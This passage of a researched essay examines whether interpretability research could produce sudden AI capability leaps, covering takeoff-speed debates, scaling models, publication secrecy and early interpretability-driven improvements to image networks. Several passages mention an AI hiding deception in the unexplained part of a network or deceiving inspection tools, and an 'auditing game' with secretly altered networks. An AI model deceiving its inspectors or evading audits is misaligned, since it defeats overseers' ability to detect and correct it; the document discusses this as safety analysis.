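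The engineer Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, points out that the program's successor, AlphaZero, trained with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips on far more games than any expert could play in a lifetime. Measured by the number of games it needed, it learned no more efficiently than a person. A small program can also simulate Go exactly, so each practice game takes little time or equipment. Under those conditions a simple algorithm can rediscover details that took people centuries to learn, but it may do much worse in a field where each trial takes a laboratory and a month. DeepMind achieved its result by discarding what the earlier networks had learned and training again, not by working out what that knowledge was.

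### The cortex as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, believes that intelligence has a compact core and that language models lack it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) bases his case on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as more or less one learning algorithm, spread over about 100 million similar units, that starts out random and learns to see, talk and plan. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works. He argues that if any of them were right and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did what the cortex does, but the simulations so far are rudimentary. He concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

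His second argument is that this algorithm has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and a commenter on the post estimates that about one megabyte of that codes for the brain. An adult brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, far too many to list in that space, so most of the detail has to come from experience. People with this same brain design later invented farming, science and rockets.

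The genome argument only partly supports Byrnes's conclusion. It shows that a short learning algorithm can produce a capable mind, but the code that trains a Transformer is also short, at well under a megabyte. The argument doesn't show that the brain's method would need less computing power than today's methods. Even a megabyte is about 500 pages of text, which would be hard to decipher if nobody could read the language.

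Byrnes nevertheless makes specific guesses. He thinks human-level AI will need something like one gaming graphics card, even for training, and 1,000 times less training compute than the language models of 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so his guess implies about 2 × 10²². The two guesses are slightly inconsistent, since a card that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would take more than six years to do that many. But he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips, which would finish in about two months at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each.

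He also guesses that getting from the new method's first impressive result to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes reasons that a language model becomes useful early by imitating what people write, while a brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did. By the time it could do any intellectual work that language models can't, its designers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then add neurons, run the system faster, make more copies of it, and look up any missing tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers, so the AI wouldn't have to improve itself to reach superintelligence.

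Byrnes's jump needs a new learning algorithm. It doesn't require anyone to explain a trained language model, and such an explanation may not help. Interpretability uncovers what the model has learned, and people already know its learning algorithm because they wrote it. One possible exception is that a language model can pick up a new pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. The weights must therefore contain some learned procedure for learning, and researchers might find a way to copy it. But if Byrnes is right that language models lack the core, that procedure isn't the core. On his account, the dangerous research would be neuroscience or work on new learning algorithms.

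### The climb through the human range

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied at length in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. Part of his reply repeats Paul Christiano's argument that weaker versions of a new method would come first and smooth the transition. The rest discusses what would happen if a compact core exists. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet it took years of research to reach today's models. He also thinks the brain is much more complex than a language model. Byrnes answers, in a note he added in July 2026, that the long tail of improvements to language models comes largely from their dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

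Greenblatt expects developers to mix methods. They could train an early brain-like system to imitate the best human data, using perhaps 10²⁶ operations, and get useful work from it long before it reached full strength. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means, and a device in her head that made her repeat his words would only hold her back. Greenblatt replies that the brain's own algorithm needn't use imitation, as long as engineers can find some way to exploit the data. Engineers usually find a way to use data they already have, but nobody can test whether the two methods combine until the new one exists.

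His most useful contribution is an estimate of how wide the human range is. He measures ability in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far a person stands from the average. A skilled Go player might be 2 above the median, and strongly superhuman play about 7.5. AlphaZero seems to have gained 2 to 4 for every tenfold increase in compute, so the climb would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 per tenfold increase once systems match the best people. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) similarly finds about 1, with big error bars, by comparing the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At 1.2, the same climb of 5.5 standard deviations takes

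10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 40,000

times as much effective compute, or more than four and a half years of progress at the historical rate of tenfold a year. A new method might climb faster than language models have, but AlphaZero is Byrnes's own analogy, and even its path needed a hundredfold increase or so.

Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were decent players that a new method far surpassed. Greenblatt notes that under this analogy, language models would do a large share of human work before the new method arrived, and the new method would then need vast computing resources to beat the best people. The analogy therefore fits poorly with Byrnes's scenario of a small team with a graphics card.

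Another commenter asks why the core should be a single thing. The brain might depend on 20 innovations, each hard to find, and the genome has plenty of room for them. Natural selection works by small steps that each have to be useful, so a brain with only some of the innovations should work to some extent. Someone else objects that people who copy a modern steam engine part by part may have nothing that runs until they add the last part, even though its inventors reached the design through cruder engines that all worked. Both can be right, because researchers may not come to understand the parts of a brain in the order the parts evolved.

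### How much better than a brain

Cannell accepts that the brain runs on a good algorithm but denies that researchers are far behind it. He argues that the brain is close to a practical limit, where a designer can't improve one quality, such as speed, without giving up another, such as energy use. He draws a comparison with video game programmers, who came close to the limits of each new console or graphics card within a few years. No programmer, however clever, will run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari. Natural selection and human researchers both arrived at neural networks after long searches, so he thinks it unlikely that everyone has missed a radically better design.

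He bases his estimate of the compute needed to train a human-level system on the brain. He assumes the brain performs about 10¹⁴ connection events a second, which may correspond to 10¹⁶ ordinary operations a second on a graphics chip, and counts these over 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. After adjusting for the way chips handle memory, he gets 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. The table compares this and the other estimates with the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4.

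| Estimate for a human-level system | Training operations | Saving against Grok 4 | Years of progress at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2 × 10²² | 25,000× | 4.4 |
| Human lifetime, from a comment on Byrnes's post | 3 × 10²³ | 1,700× | 3.2 |
| Cannell, low | 10²⁴ | 500× | 2.7 |
| Cannell, high | 10²⁶ | 5× | 0.7 |

Even Byrnes's figure falls well short of ten years' progress if treated purely as a saving in compute. But that understates his claim, because he thinks the new system would do things that no language model could do with any amount of compute, which would make a compute-equivalent gain meaningless. Cannell's own figures allow a gain of up to 500-fold for anyone who could match the brain.

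Much of his evidence concerns energy and hardware, and it doesn't settle how good the brain's learning rule is. Two designers can both choose neural networks but train them with very different rules. People need only a small amount of language to learn from, which suggests that the brain uses data better in some way, however many operations it uses.

### A million small skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical version of the opposite view, in which ability consists of a great many separate skills. A network either has a skill or lacks it, each skill takes up about the same amount of the network, and training picks up the most frequently used ones first. The frequency with which text calls for the skill of rank k follows a power law:

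pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

A network that has learned the first n skills still loses accuracy wherever it needs one of the others. The reducible loss, meaning the part of the loss that better learning could remove, is therefore proportional to the sum of the remaining frequencies:

R(n) ∝ Σ pₖ for k > n, which is approximately proportional to n^(−α)

This explains why the loss of language models falls smoothly with size even though they often seem to acquire particular abilities abruptly. Many small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues reproduced the effect in small networks on an artificial task with many parts. In real language models, they found groups of predictions that look like separate skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or knowing where to break a line, though this evidence is more tentative.

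For language models, α is about 0.08. Suppose a network has a million skills, and researchers understand one of them completely and write it by hand in a form that requires no compute to run. The network now has room for one more skill. Its reducible loss falls by a fraction α/n, where n is the number of skills, which here is 0.000008 per cent. The reduction is the same whether the researchers chose the most common skill or the rarest, because each takes up the same space. To halve the reducible loss, the network would need about 5,800 times as many skills.

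A better learning algorithm could do far more. If it let the network learn each skill with a tenth of the resources, the network would have ten times as many skills. If it changed the exponent from α to a larger value β, an improved network with n skills would match an old one with n^(β/α) skills, ignoring a small change in the constant, and the advantage would grow with scale.

| Change | Equivalent increase in skills, starting from 10⁶ | Starting from 10⁹ |
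|---|---|---|
| One skill written by hand | 1.000001× | 1.000000001× |
| 1,000 skills written by hand | 1.001× | 1.000001× |
| Every skill ten times cheaper | 10× | 10× |
| Exponent 0.10 instead of 0.08 | 32× | 180× |
| Exponent 0.16 instead of 0.08 | 1,000,000× | 10⁹× |

So a sudden gain from understanding would have to come from the lower rows. But in this model α depends on how often each skill is needed, which a cleverer learner can't change, though it could change how the work divides into skills. The network that learned clock arithmetic used one trigonometric method for all 12,769 possible sums, where a network that memorised them would have needed an entry for each. People who believe in a compact core think much more of intelligence can be compressed like this. But ordinary training found the trigonometric method without help, and it finds the most widely useful skills first, so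 the best general methods may already be in the weights of large models.

The model also weights skills by how often they occur in text, not by how valuable they are. The skill of inventing a better learning algorithm rarely appears in a corpus, so it would barely affect the loss, but a person or an AI that had it might change the whole curve.

### Would someone have found it already?

Thousands of researchers with billions of dollars have been looking for better learning algorithms. If a much better one existed, the argument goes, one of them would have found it, and Cannell counts every further year without a sudden leap as evidence against one. How strong this evidence is depends on how good the search has been. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a far better algorithm exists and that it doesn't, and believes that the search so far would have found it with probability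 q. After the search fails, the probability that it exists is

(1 − q) / (2 − q)

which is 9 per cent if q is 0.9, but 33 per cent if q is only 0.5.

Byrnes concedes that potentially very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, though he can name a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. In 2025 he also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unproven despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame. People proved it with AI in November 2026, so very able people had spent more than 150 years missing a proof that was possible all along.

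A result from October 2026 is closer to the question, because it concerns an algorithm. The 3-SAT problem asks whether n statements can each be made true or false so that a list of conditions holds, where each condition involves three of the statements. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists had worked on the problem for decades, and most accepted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the number of steps any method needs grows exponentially with n. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describes how OpenAI's AI found a faster method, with a computer-checked proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October, with no human input.

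So expert consensus and decades of failure are weaker evidence than they seemed, and anyone who had set q at 0.9 has a reason to lower it. The simpler proofs also show how quickly people can absorb such a discovery once they know it exists. But two companies published the result in the same month, so an idea that stays hidden for decades won't necessarily be one group's secret once found. The result also concerns a logic problem, so it isn't direct evidence about whether interpretability would turn up such ideas.

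The result weakens Byrnes's reason for thinking that language models lack the core. In February 2026 he told Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he still expected a new kind of AI to overtake language models. He withdrew his earlier word "plateau" because language models keep improving, as chess engines do, and he admitted that he would have been surprised by how capable they had become. But he thought they would struggle more the further they went into territory that no human had explored. Eight months later, a language model found an algorithm that most experts had thought impossible. Mathematics may be a favourable case, though, because a computer can check every step, which it can't do for founding a company.

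A faster algorithm for 3-SAT is also far from being a better way to train AI. The new algorithm is asymptotically faster, which means it is faster whenever the number of variables, n, is above some threshold, and that threshold can be far beyond any practical size. The best earlier methods took about 2^(0.39n) steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a new one takes 2^(n^0.9). At 100 variables, the old method needs 2³⁹ steps and the new one 2⁶³, about 17 million times as many. The new one becomes faster only beyond roughly 12,000 variables, where both need around 2^4,800 steps, more than any computer could ever complete.

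These bounds also describe the worst case, the hardest possible list of conditions. Engineers who check chip designs can routinely solve SAT problems with more than a million variables because real problems have a structure that their programs exploit. Similarly, finding the best possible weights for a network is extremely hard in the worst case, but developers don't need the best weights, and ordinary training finds good ones on real data. Some theorems that certain learning problems are hard assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time, and they have lost that support. This removes a reason to think a much faster learning algorithm is impossible, but to show that one exists, someone would have to train a model with it and measure the compute it saves.

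## Whether partial understanding would pay off before full understanding

Researchers will understand part of a large language model long before they understand all of it. If understanding each part yields a saving, developers will adopt the savings as they come, and progress will look ordinary. A leap is more likely if partial understanding is worth little and the last few pieces bring most of the gain. An older debate about powerful technologies also depends on whether a nearly finished technology is nearly as useful as a finished one.

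### The slightly worse version

The best-known case for gradual gains comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, says Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would itself transform the economy, so the world would already have changed a great deal by the time the extremely capable one arrived.

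He also makes the argument in terms of money. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits for those six months.

Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, although he thinks it would change the world sooner than a fast one would. His test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be very fast. He later put the chance of a faster takeoff at about 30 per cent.

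Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in a written chat in September 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions have forerunners but denied that a forerunner's effects are proportional to how much of the final technology it contains. He argued that an AI built with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability of one built with all 20. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology, yet none has got a tenth of the way to the Moon. The Wright brothers made prototypes before their Flyer, but none was simply a slower version of it. He also knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that used almost all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

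Christiano's essay had already answered the point about chimpanzees. Natural selection did not favour apes for their skill with technology, so the lack of a moderately skilled one is weak evidence. Engineers do want useful machines, and they would build a moderately good one. Yudkowsky replied, as he had to Hanson, that a modest change to a brain can have an enormous effect, whatever selection was favouring at the time. Both points can be true, because engineers will look for useful intermediate designs but such designs may not exist.

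Yudkowsky's other example was a nuclear reactor. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of those neutrons that go on to split another atom. He contrasted a factor of 0.999 with one of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 in the first case and grow to about 22 billion in the second. He used this against Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky said that may be true, but the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour.

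The reactor is a less worrying comparison if the generations are long. A neutron generation lasts a small fraction of a second. If each generation of self-improving AI took a month, a factor of 1.001 would take 58 years to produce a doubling. Crossing the threshold would therefore cause a jump only if the factor rose well above one or the generations were very short.

In the chat, Christiano said that the size of any jump depends on when people build the first version of a technology. If they build it while it is still nearly useless, as he thought OpenAI had done with its coding assistant Codex, the technology becomes important gradually. A jump happens only if the first version is already powerful. That can happen in a neglected field, where rapid progress is easier because nobody has spent much on it. But he expected companies to spend enormous sums on every technology that mattered to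 AI.

This argument is weaker for interpretability than for AI as a whole. One forum commenter made the general objection by pointing out that when the Wright brothers began, many inventors had worked on balloons and airships but few on heavier-than-air machines. Similarly, many people work on making AI cheaper, but only a few have tried to replace trained networks with written-out algorithms. Heavy competition makes a large gain from the usual methods unlikely, but it may not make one unlikely from a method that hardly anyone has tried.

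Christiano and Yudkowsky found few predictions to bet on. In early 2022 they settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Christiano thought 8 per cent likely and Yudkowsky more than 16 per cent. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had reached the gold standard, and Christiano conceded. Yudkowsky had given this outcome roughly twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who was undecided between their views should now favour Yudkowsky's by roughly two to one. That is a small shift, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a reason to make it smaller. The systems solved five of the six problems, and those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. The bet was also about how soon AI would improve, so its result is weak evidence about whether useful forerunners come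 first.

### Understanding against trial and error

Partial understanding helps a designer only if it suggests improvements that other people haven't already found by experiment. Olah made this point in 2019, in the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He called ordinary machine learning and neural architecture search, in which a program automatically tries out many network designs, "formidable competitors". Design from understanding would have to improve a great deal to compete with either. He therefore expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it sped up capabilities, and thought it had already brought such benefits. He said he would be more cautious if it already seemed to be speeding up capabilities.

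He gave the example of InceptionV1, an image-classification network whose neurons for detecting three-dimensional curvature all form in one place. After studying the network for a long time, his team concluded that adding neurons there might help it recognize curved shapes. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and produced much better results.

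Olah still thought understanding had potential because researchers learn so little from an ordinary experiment. They see only whether the loss went up or down, which he put at one or two bits of information. Someone who understood the resulting network might learn orders of magnitude more from the same run. Finding the best of 1,000 designs takes about ten perfectly informative yes-or-no results, so in principle a single run that yielded ten bits could be enough. That would reduce the number of runs needed to find the best design, but it wouldn't by itself reduce the compute needed to train it.

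In the same comments, Byrnes said he thought explaining a trained network's weights was great for safety, while explaining why an architecture or training method works well did a lot for capabilities and not much for safety. Olah replied that many people expect understanding the weights to lead to understanding the method. He had asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted steps they could take to improve their models. He expected interpretability research to grow much faster once it could offer such steps, which would also be when it began to help capabilities.

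Gradual progress in understanding AI could have a fairly abrupt effect. Few people will work on designing AI from understanding as long as trial and error works better. Once that changes, money and talent could arrive quickly, and several years' worth of improvements might come in one year. But these people would work for many companies, so the likely result is a burst of small gains that no single group controls.

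Understanding can also be useful without beating trial and error, because researchers can combine the two. Another commenter imagined theorists who explain why the current best models work, and experimenters who read their papers. The explanations rule out many designs, so the experimenters search more efficiently and find better models, which nobody understands yet. An explanation that rules out half of the designs worth testing roughly halves the work of the search. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University credits informal analysis of attention with many improvements.

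Nanda expects the effects of his own work to be harder to trace. Hobbhahn and Chan had cited his study of modular addition as research that might improve capabilities in the long run. They worried that other people might use it to understand how networks come to generalise quickly, and then change training so that models learn faster. Nanda thought people should worry least about this kind of interpretability, because it concerns toy models far from the state of the art. If it did contribute, his best guess was "a pretty indirect and diffuse trajectory". It might further the science of deep learning or attract people to the field, and some of the later research might then improve models.

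Such a path takes time and passes through many research groups, most of which publish. By the time it produces a gain, several companies can probably use it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team has since moved away from trying to recover whole algorithms and towards problems on today's models where it can test whether its methods help. If other teams do the same, developers will be working with partial understanding for a long time.

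### Replacing a network piece by piece

The gains so far have come from using knowledge to improve training. RicG's scheme would instead replace parts of a trained network with ordinary code. The part left unconverted would limit the saving, which engineers call Amdahl's law. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* has applied the law to takeoff in general. It can also be illustrated for a single network, using invented numbers that no one in this debate has proposed.

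The earlier calculation treated the new code as free. Suppose instead that code takes over a share p of the network's computation and does that part s times more cheaply. The cost of running the whole system falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The table below shows the gains if the code uses 1/1,000 as much compute as what it replaces. The last column counts each saving as a full gain in effective compute, which overstates the gain because the network has already been trained.

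| Share of computation replaced | Overall gain | Equivalent progress at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4 months |
| 90% | 9.9× | 12 months |
| 99% | 91× | 2.0 years |
| 99.9% | 500× | 2.7 years |
| 100% | 1,000× | 3.0 years |

Replacing the final 1 per cent of the network brings a further 11-fold gain. The gains from replacement therefore come late, and whether they come suddenly depends on how fast the unexplained part of the network shrinks.

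If researchers explain another tenth of the network every year, the system is 9.9 times cheaper to run after nine years, and the tenth year alone makes it another 101 times cheaper. That is a leap by most standards, although it equals only about two years of combined progress at the historical rate. If they instead halve the unexplained part every year, the gain roughly doubles each year for seven or eight years, which is slower than the historical 2.5× a year for algorithms, and then levels off near 1,000×. If each part is harder to explain than the one before, the gain may stall at a factor of two or three.

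Evidence from language models suggests that the later parts are harder to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found short descriptions for at most 31 per cent of the weights, even in a network whose design makes it easier to study. Replacing that share of the weights would reduce the compute the system needs by a factor of about 1.4.

However, developers could leave out the last piece instead of waiting for it. A system made only of the explained 99 per cent would cost about a thousandth as much to run and would do the job less well, but customers might prefer it for many purposes. This would be Christiano's slightly worse version, and if developers sold it, much of the gain would come sooner. Christiano similarly expects that just before machines take over a process completely, the people still in it will be improving the output only modestly, so removing them won't suddenly clear a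 bottleneck.

Partial understanding might not pay off in the case Yudkowsky describes, where developers have 19 insights out of 20. If the missing 1 per cent is what lets the system make sense of an unfamiliar problem, the version without it may be useless, and developers have to keep running the compute-heavy part until they can explain it. Hayes and colleagues' experiment weakly supports him. The attention heads that were easiest to replace probably contributed little in two of their models, so the heads that are hard to explain may be the ones that matter. The experiment covered only one component of fairly small models, but it is a reason not to count on an early version that uses much less compute and works nearly as well.

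Unlike replacing parts of a network, each improvement to the training recipe applies to the whole network. A change that cuts training compute by a fifth gives a gain of 1.25× as soon as a developer adopts it. Ten such changes give 9.3× if their gains multiply fully. To save as much compute by replacement, researchers would have to convert about 89 per cent of the network. Developers can test training changes one at a time and keep those that help. Real gains overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and some changes may work only in combination, but none of them requires a complete explanation of a model. Interpretability is therefore more likely to produce early gains by improving training. If there is a late leap, it is more likely to come from replacement.

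Steady technical progress can still have economic effects that look sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose AI's part starts at 0.1 per cent of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. In the first year, AI's doubling adds only 0.1 per cent to output, which is hardly noticeable. In the eleventh year, AI's part is still doubling at the same rate, but it becomes the larger part and total output grows by 45 per cent.

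### Enough understanding to be dangerous

Gradual gains could still be dangerous if they make AI more capable before they make it safer. In the 2019 comments, one reader worried that "some understanding here may be more dangerous than no understanding", because it might be enough to build something powerful but not enough to control it. An earlier comment described a scenario in which opaque networks never reach general intelligence, while moderately well-designed systems reach it but aren't reliable enough to align.

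Hubinger thought opaque methods would probably be enough on their own, because evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search and black-box training was already producing powerful systems. He compared the possible designs to roads, some shorter and some safer. Understanding opens up new roads, and if one of them is the shortest of all and safer than the previous shortest road, even people who care only about speed will take it.

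Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the form of the argument behind this worry. He argued that understanding AI better directly makes people more likely to build systems that are useful and do what they want, as in almost every branch of science and engineering. The worry relies on an indirect effect. It assumes that there is a range of understanding within which people can build capable systems but not safe ones, and that the field is still below that range. Shah gives an argument less weight the more such steps it needs. He also thought this one had an odd implication. If reaching that range is fatal, people will reach it and die before they solve alignment, so the best plan would be to race towards full understanding, or to work in secret until the systems are safe.

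In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, held in August 2019, Shah said that gradual development would let people correct AI systems as they went. He also thought that more powerful systems would become easier to interpret, because they would use concepts that people also use, such as objects, causes and deception. He acknowledged that his outlook would not be very accurate if takeoff were discontinuous, which he didn't expect. His answer assumes gradual progress, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

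The dangerous range is also more plausible than his reply suggests, because safety and capability may depend on understanding in different ways. Another commenter argued that a little more transparency doesn't bring a little more security. One reason might be that even if people can explain 99 per cent of a network, an AI's deception could be in the other 1 per cent. A training improvement, by contrast, raises capability at once. In that case, partial understanding would raise capability steadily, but much of the security would come only with full understanding.

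Some safety benefits come before full understanding. In Hubinger's account, Olah's main hope is that developers will inspect a model before releasing it, find that it has learned the wrong thing, and retrain it. Olah's team practised this with the "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to identify the change by looking inside the network, without seeing the pictures it gets wrong. Such inspections can catch ordinary faults with only partial understanding, but Hubinger adds that they work as long as the AI isn't trying to deceive the tools.

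Partial understanding may also go out of date. In a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, James Payor described a cycle in which interpretability helps people understand their networks, someone uses that understanding to design a better architecture or train a larger model, and researchers then have a new, more complicated network to explain. If he is right, people might understand only a small share of the best model for years, however much they learn, and the late gains from replacement would stay out of reach.

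### Publishing, withholding and stockpiling

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI. But he thinks that if it succeeds well enough to make a strategic difference, it will stumble on serious capability improvements "before it saves us". Olah expected interpretability to bring benefits before any acceleration. They can both be right, because Olah was describing the earliest benefits, while Soares meant those that would be decisive for safety. Tools that catch simple faults could come first, then insights that improve models, and much later an understanding good enough to control a far more capable AI.

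Soares concludes that interpretability researchers should stop publishing before they reach the insights that improve models. He would like a network of people from different organisations who share their findings and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thinks secrecy is much more important for research aimed directly at capabilities, and he accepts that it would slow interpretability down.

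Hobbhahn and Chan propose something less drastic. They wrote after safety researchers raised concerns about H3, an architecture discussed in *Interpretability externalities case study*, as a possible capability gain from interpretability. Under their proposal, an author chooses how widely to release each finding:

1. a private document for a few trusted people
2. a post on a specialist safety forum
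3. a public preprint
4. a conference paper

The choice depends on the finding. Another example of a known mechanism, or a tool that detects whether a network represents some concept, carries little risk. An insight into why networks work is riskier because it could lead to major changes in architecture or training. They advise caution in doubtful cases, since nobody can take an idea back once it is online. Nanda, whom they consulted, thought it was worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher, but that tracking the indirect effects would be ineffective and paralyse people.

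A forum user called 1a3orn objected to Soares that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they think of interpretability as a theory, when it is also a set of tools. Tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small repairs, as happened with cars, guns and the software libraries used to train networks. If one big insight will solve interpretability, keeping research secret does little harm, but if the solution is an excellent software package that everyone uses, secrecy could prevent it. 1a3orn would accept a world where, in five years, capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. At the historical rate of tenfold a year, six months is a gain of about 3×. This trade-off is attractive if the side effects stay that small, so the argument partly assumes that the gains are gradual.

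Another commenter had doubted that interpretability would improve capabilities, because most advances apart from scale seemed to come from people tinkering with architectures. A conversation changed the commenter's mind. As models become larger and more expensive, tinkering becomes more expensive too, and researchers may look to interpretability for ideas instead. That would gradually weaken tinkering, one of the formidable competitors Olah described. Researchers can still tinker with small models, but tinkering is an expensive way to find improvements that appear only at large scale. Knowing why a method works might help them predict which small results will hold up in a large run.

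Secrecy prevents a gain only as long as the people who have an insight don't use it and nobody else finds it. Suppose a closed network discovers ten improvements over five years, each worth 1.25×. Publishing each one when it was found would give the world a 9.3× gain in small steps, but if the members withhold them and their agreement to keep them secret then collapses, someone may get the whole gain at once. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano similarly thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI progress and then one day became willing.

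Soares intends the insights to stay within a closed network until people understand intelligence well enough to use them wisely. If that works, the gain may still arrive suddenly, but the knowledge needed to control it would arrive with it. If it fails, the network will have created a small algorithmic overhang, and the first member to break the promise of secrecy will have a head start. At the historical rate of tenfold a year, a 9.3× lead equals nearly twelve months of progress.

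Rediscovery limits how much a network can store up. If each of four rival companies independently has a 30 per cent chance every year of finding a particular improvement, the chance that none of them has found it is 24 per cent after one year and 6 per cent after two. So improvements that trial and error would soon find don't stay secret for long. Those that stay secret are hard to find without a deep understanding of networks, and they are also the most likely to be large.

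It also matters who keeps findings secret. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* warned that the researchers who hold back will be the ones who worry about alignment, so more of the fastest-developing systems will come from teams that don't worry about it. Much interpretability research also happens at companies that train leading models. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability team, which they considered the largest publisher of such work in 2023, was under pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company with capabilities. A company that stops publishing can still use an insight in its next model. Outsiders could not then copy or check the idea, and the company would get the whole gain. Soares's proposal avoids this only if members also keep their promise not to use what they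 learn, which is harder for outsiders to verify than whether members have published.

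## What interpretability has contributed to better models so far

If partial understanding pays off, some of the gains should have arrived by now. Researchers have looked inside trained networks for well over a decade, and several have credited what they saw there for a better model. Hobbhahn and Chan list three routes by which this can happen:

1. Research meant to explain networks directly produces an insight that improves them.
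2. A finding gives other researchers the idea for a new method.
3. Interpretability tools show developers what is wrong with a model, so they need fewer attempts to fix it.

In early 2023, they knew of no attempt to make networks easier to interpret that had also made them more capable. The closest was SoLU, an altered type of neuron that made networks somewhat easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. They had two papers as examples of the second route, and both teams confirmed that research on a circuit called the induction head had been a core motivation. There are more examples if we include image networks, where the third route came first.

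### Debugging an image network

In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet competition, in which programs name the object in a photograph. Its error rate was 16.4 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the runner-up, but nobody could explain in detail why it worked so well. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that without such an explanation, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". Hubinger made a similar point in 2019.

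Zeiler and Fergus ran a network backwards. They picked one active unit, set every other unit in its layer to zero, and reversed each step of the computation down to the pixels, which produced an image of whatever in the photograph had triggered that unit. When they tried this on a copy of Krizhevsky's network, they found two faults. The first layer's filters, small patterns that the network compares with each patch of the photograph, covered very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling an image too coarsely. They attributed the aliasing to the first layer, which moved its filters four pixels at a time.

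So they shrank the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four. The right answer was then missing from the network's five best guesses for 16.5 per cent of validation photographs, down from 18.1 per cent. The change also increased the first layer's computation by a factor of about 1.6, because it applied the smaller filters at four times as many positions.

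Trial and error would very probably have found the same improvement, because filter width and step size are two small whole numbers that anyone searching over designs would vary. In the same paper, enlarging the middle layers, which required no visualization, cut the error from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent. The diagnosis had cut it by about three times as much, so it was a good use of the researchers' time. A combination of six networks then reached 14.8 per cent on the test set, the best published result, but Zeiler and Fergus note that entrants in the 2013 competition had already beaten it.

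### The checkerboard patterns

In the 2019 discussion of his views, Olah's best candidate for a capability success from this kind of work was a paper he co-wrote about the checkerboard patterns that spoiled many pictures made by neural networks. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the patterns to deconvolution, the operation that networks used to turn a small image into a larger one. Each point of the small image paints a square on the large one. If the squares are three pixels wide but start only two pixels apart, neighbouring squares overlap, and every second pixel along a line is painted twice. In two dimensions the effects multiply, so some pixels are painted four times and others only once. A network could in principle learn weights that cancel the unevenness, but in practice networks struggle to.

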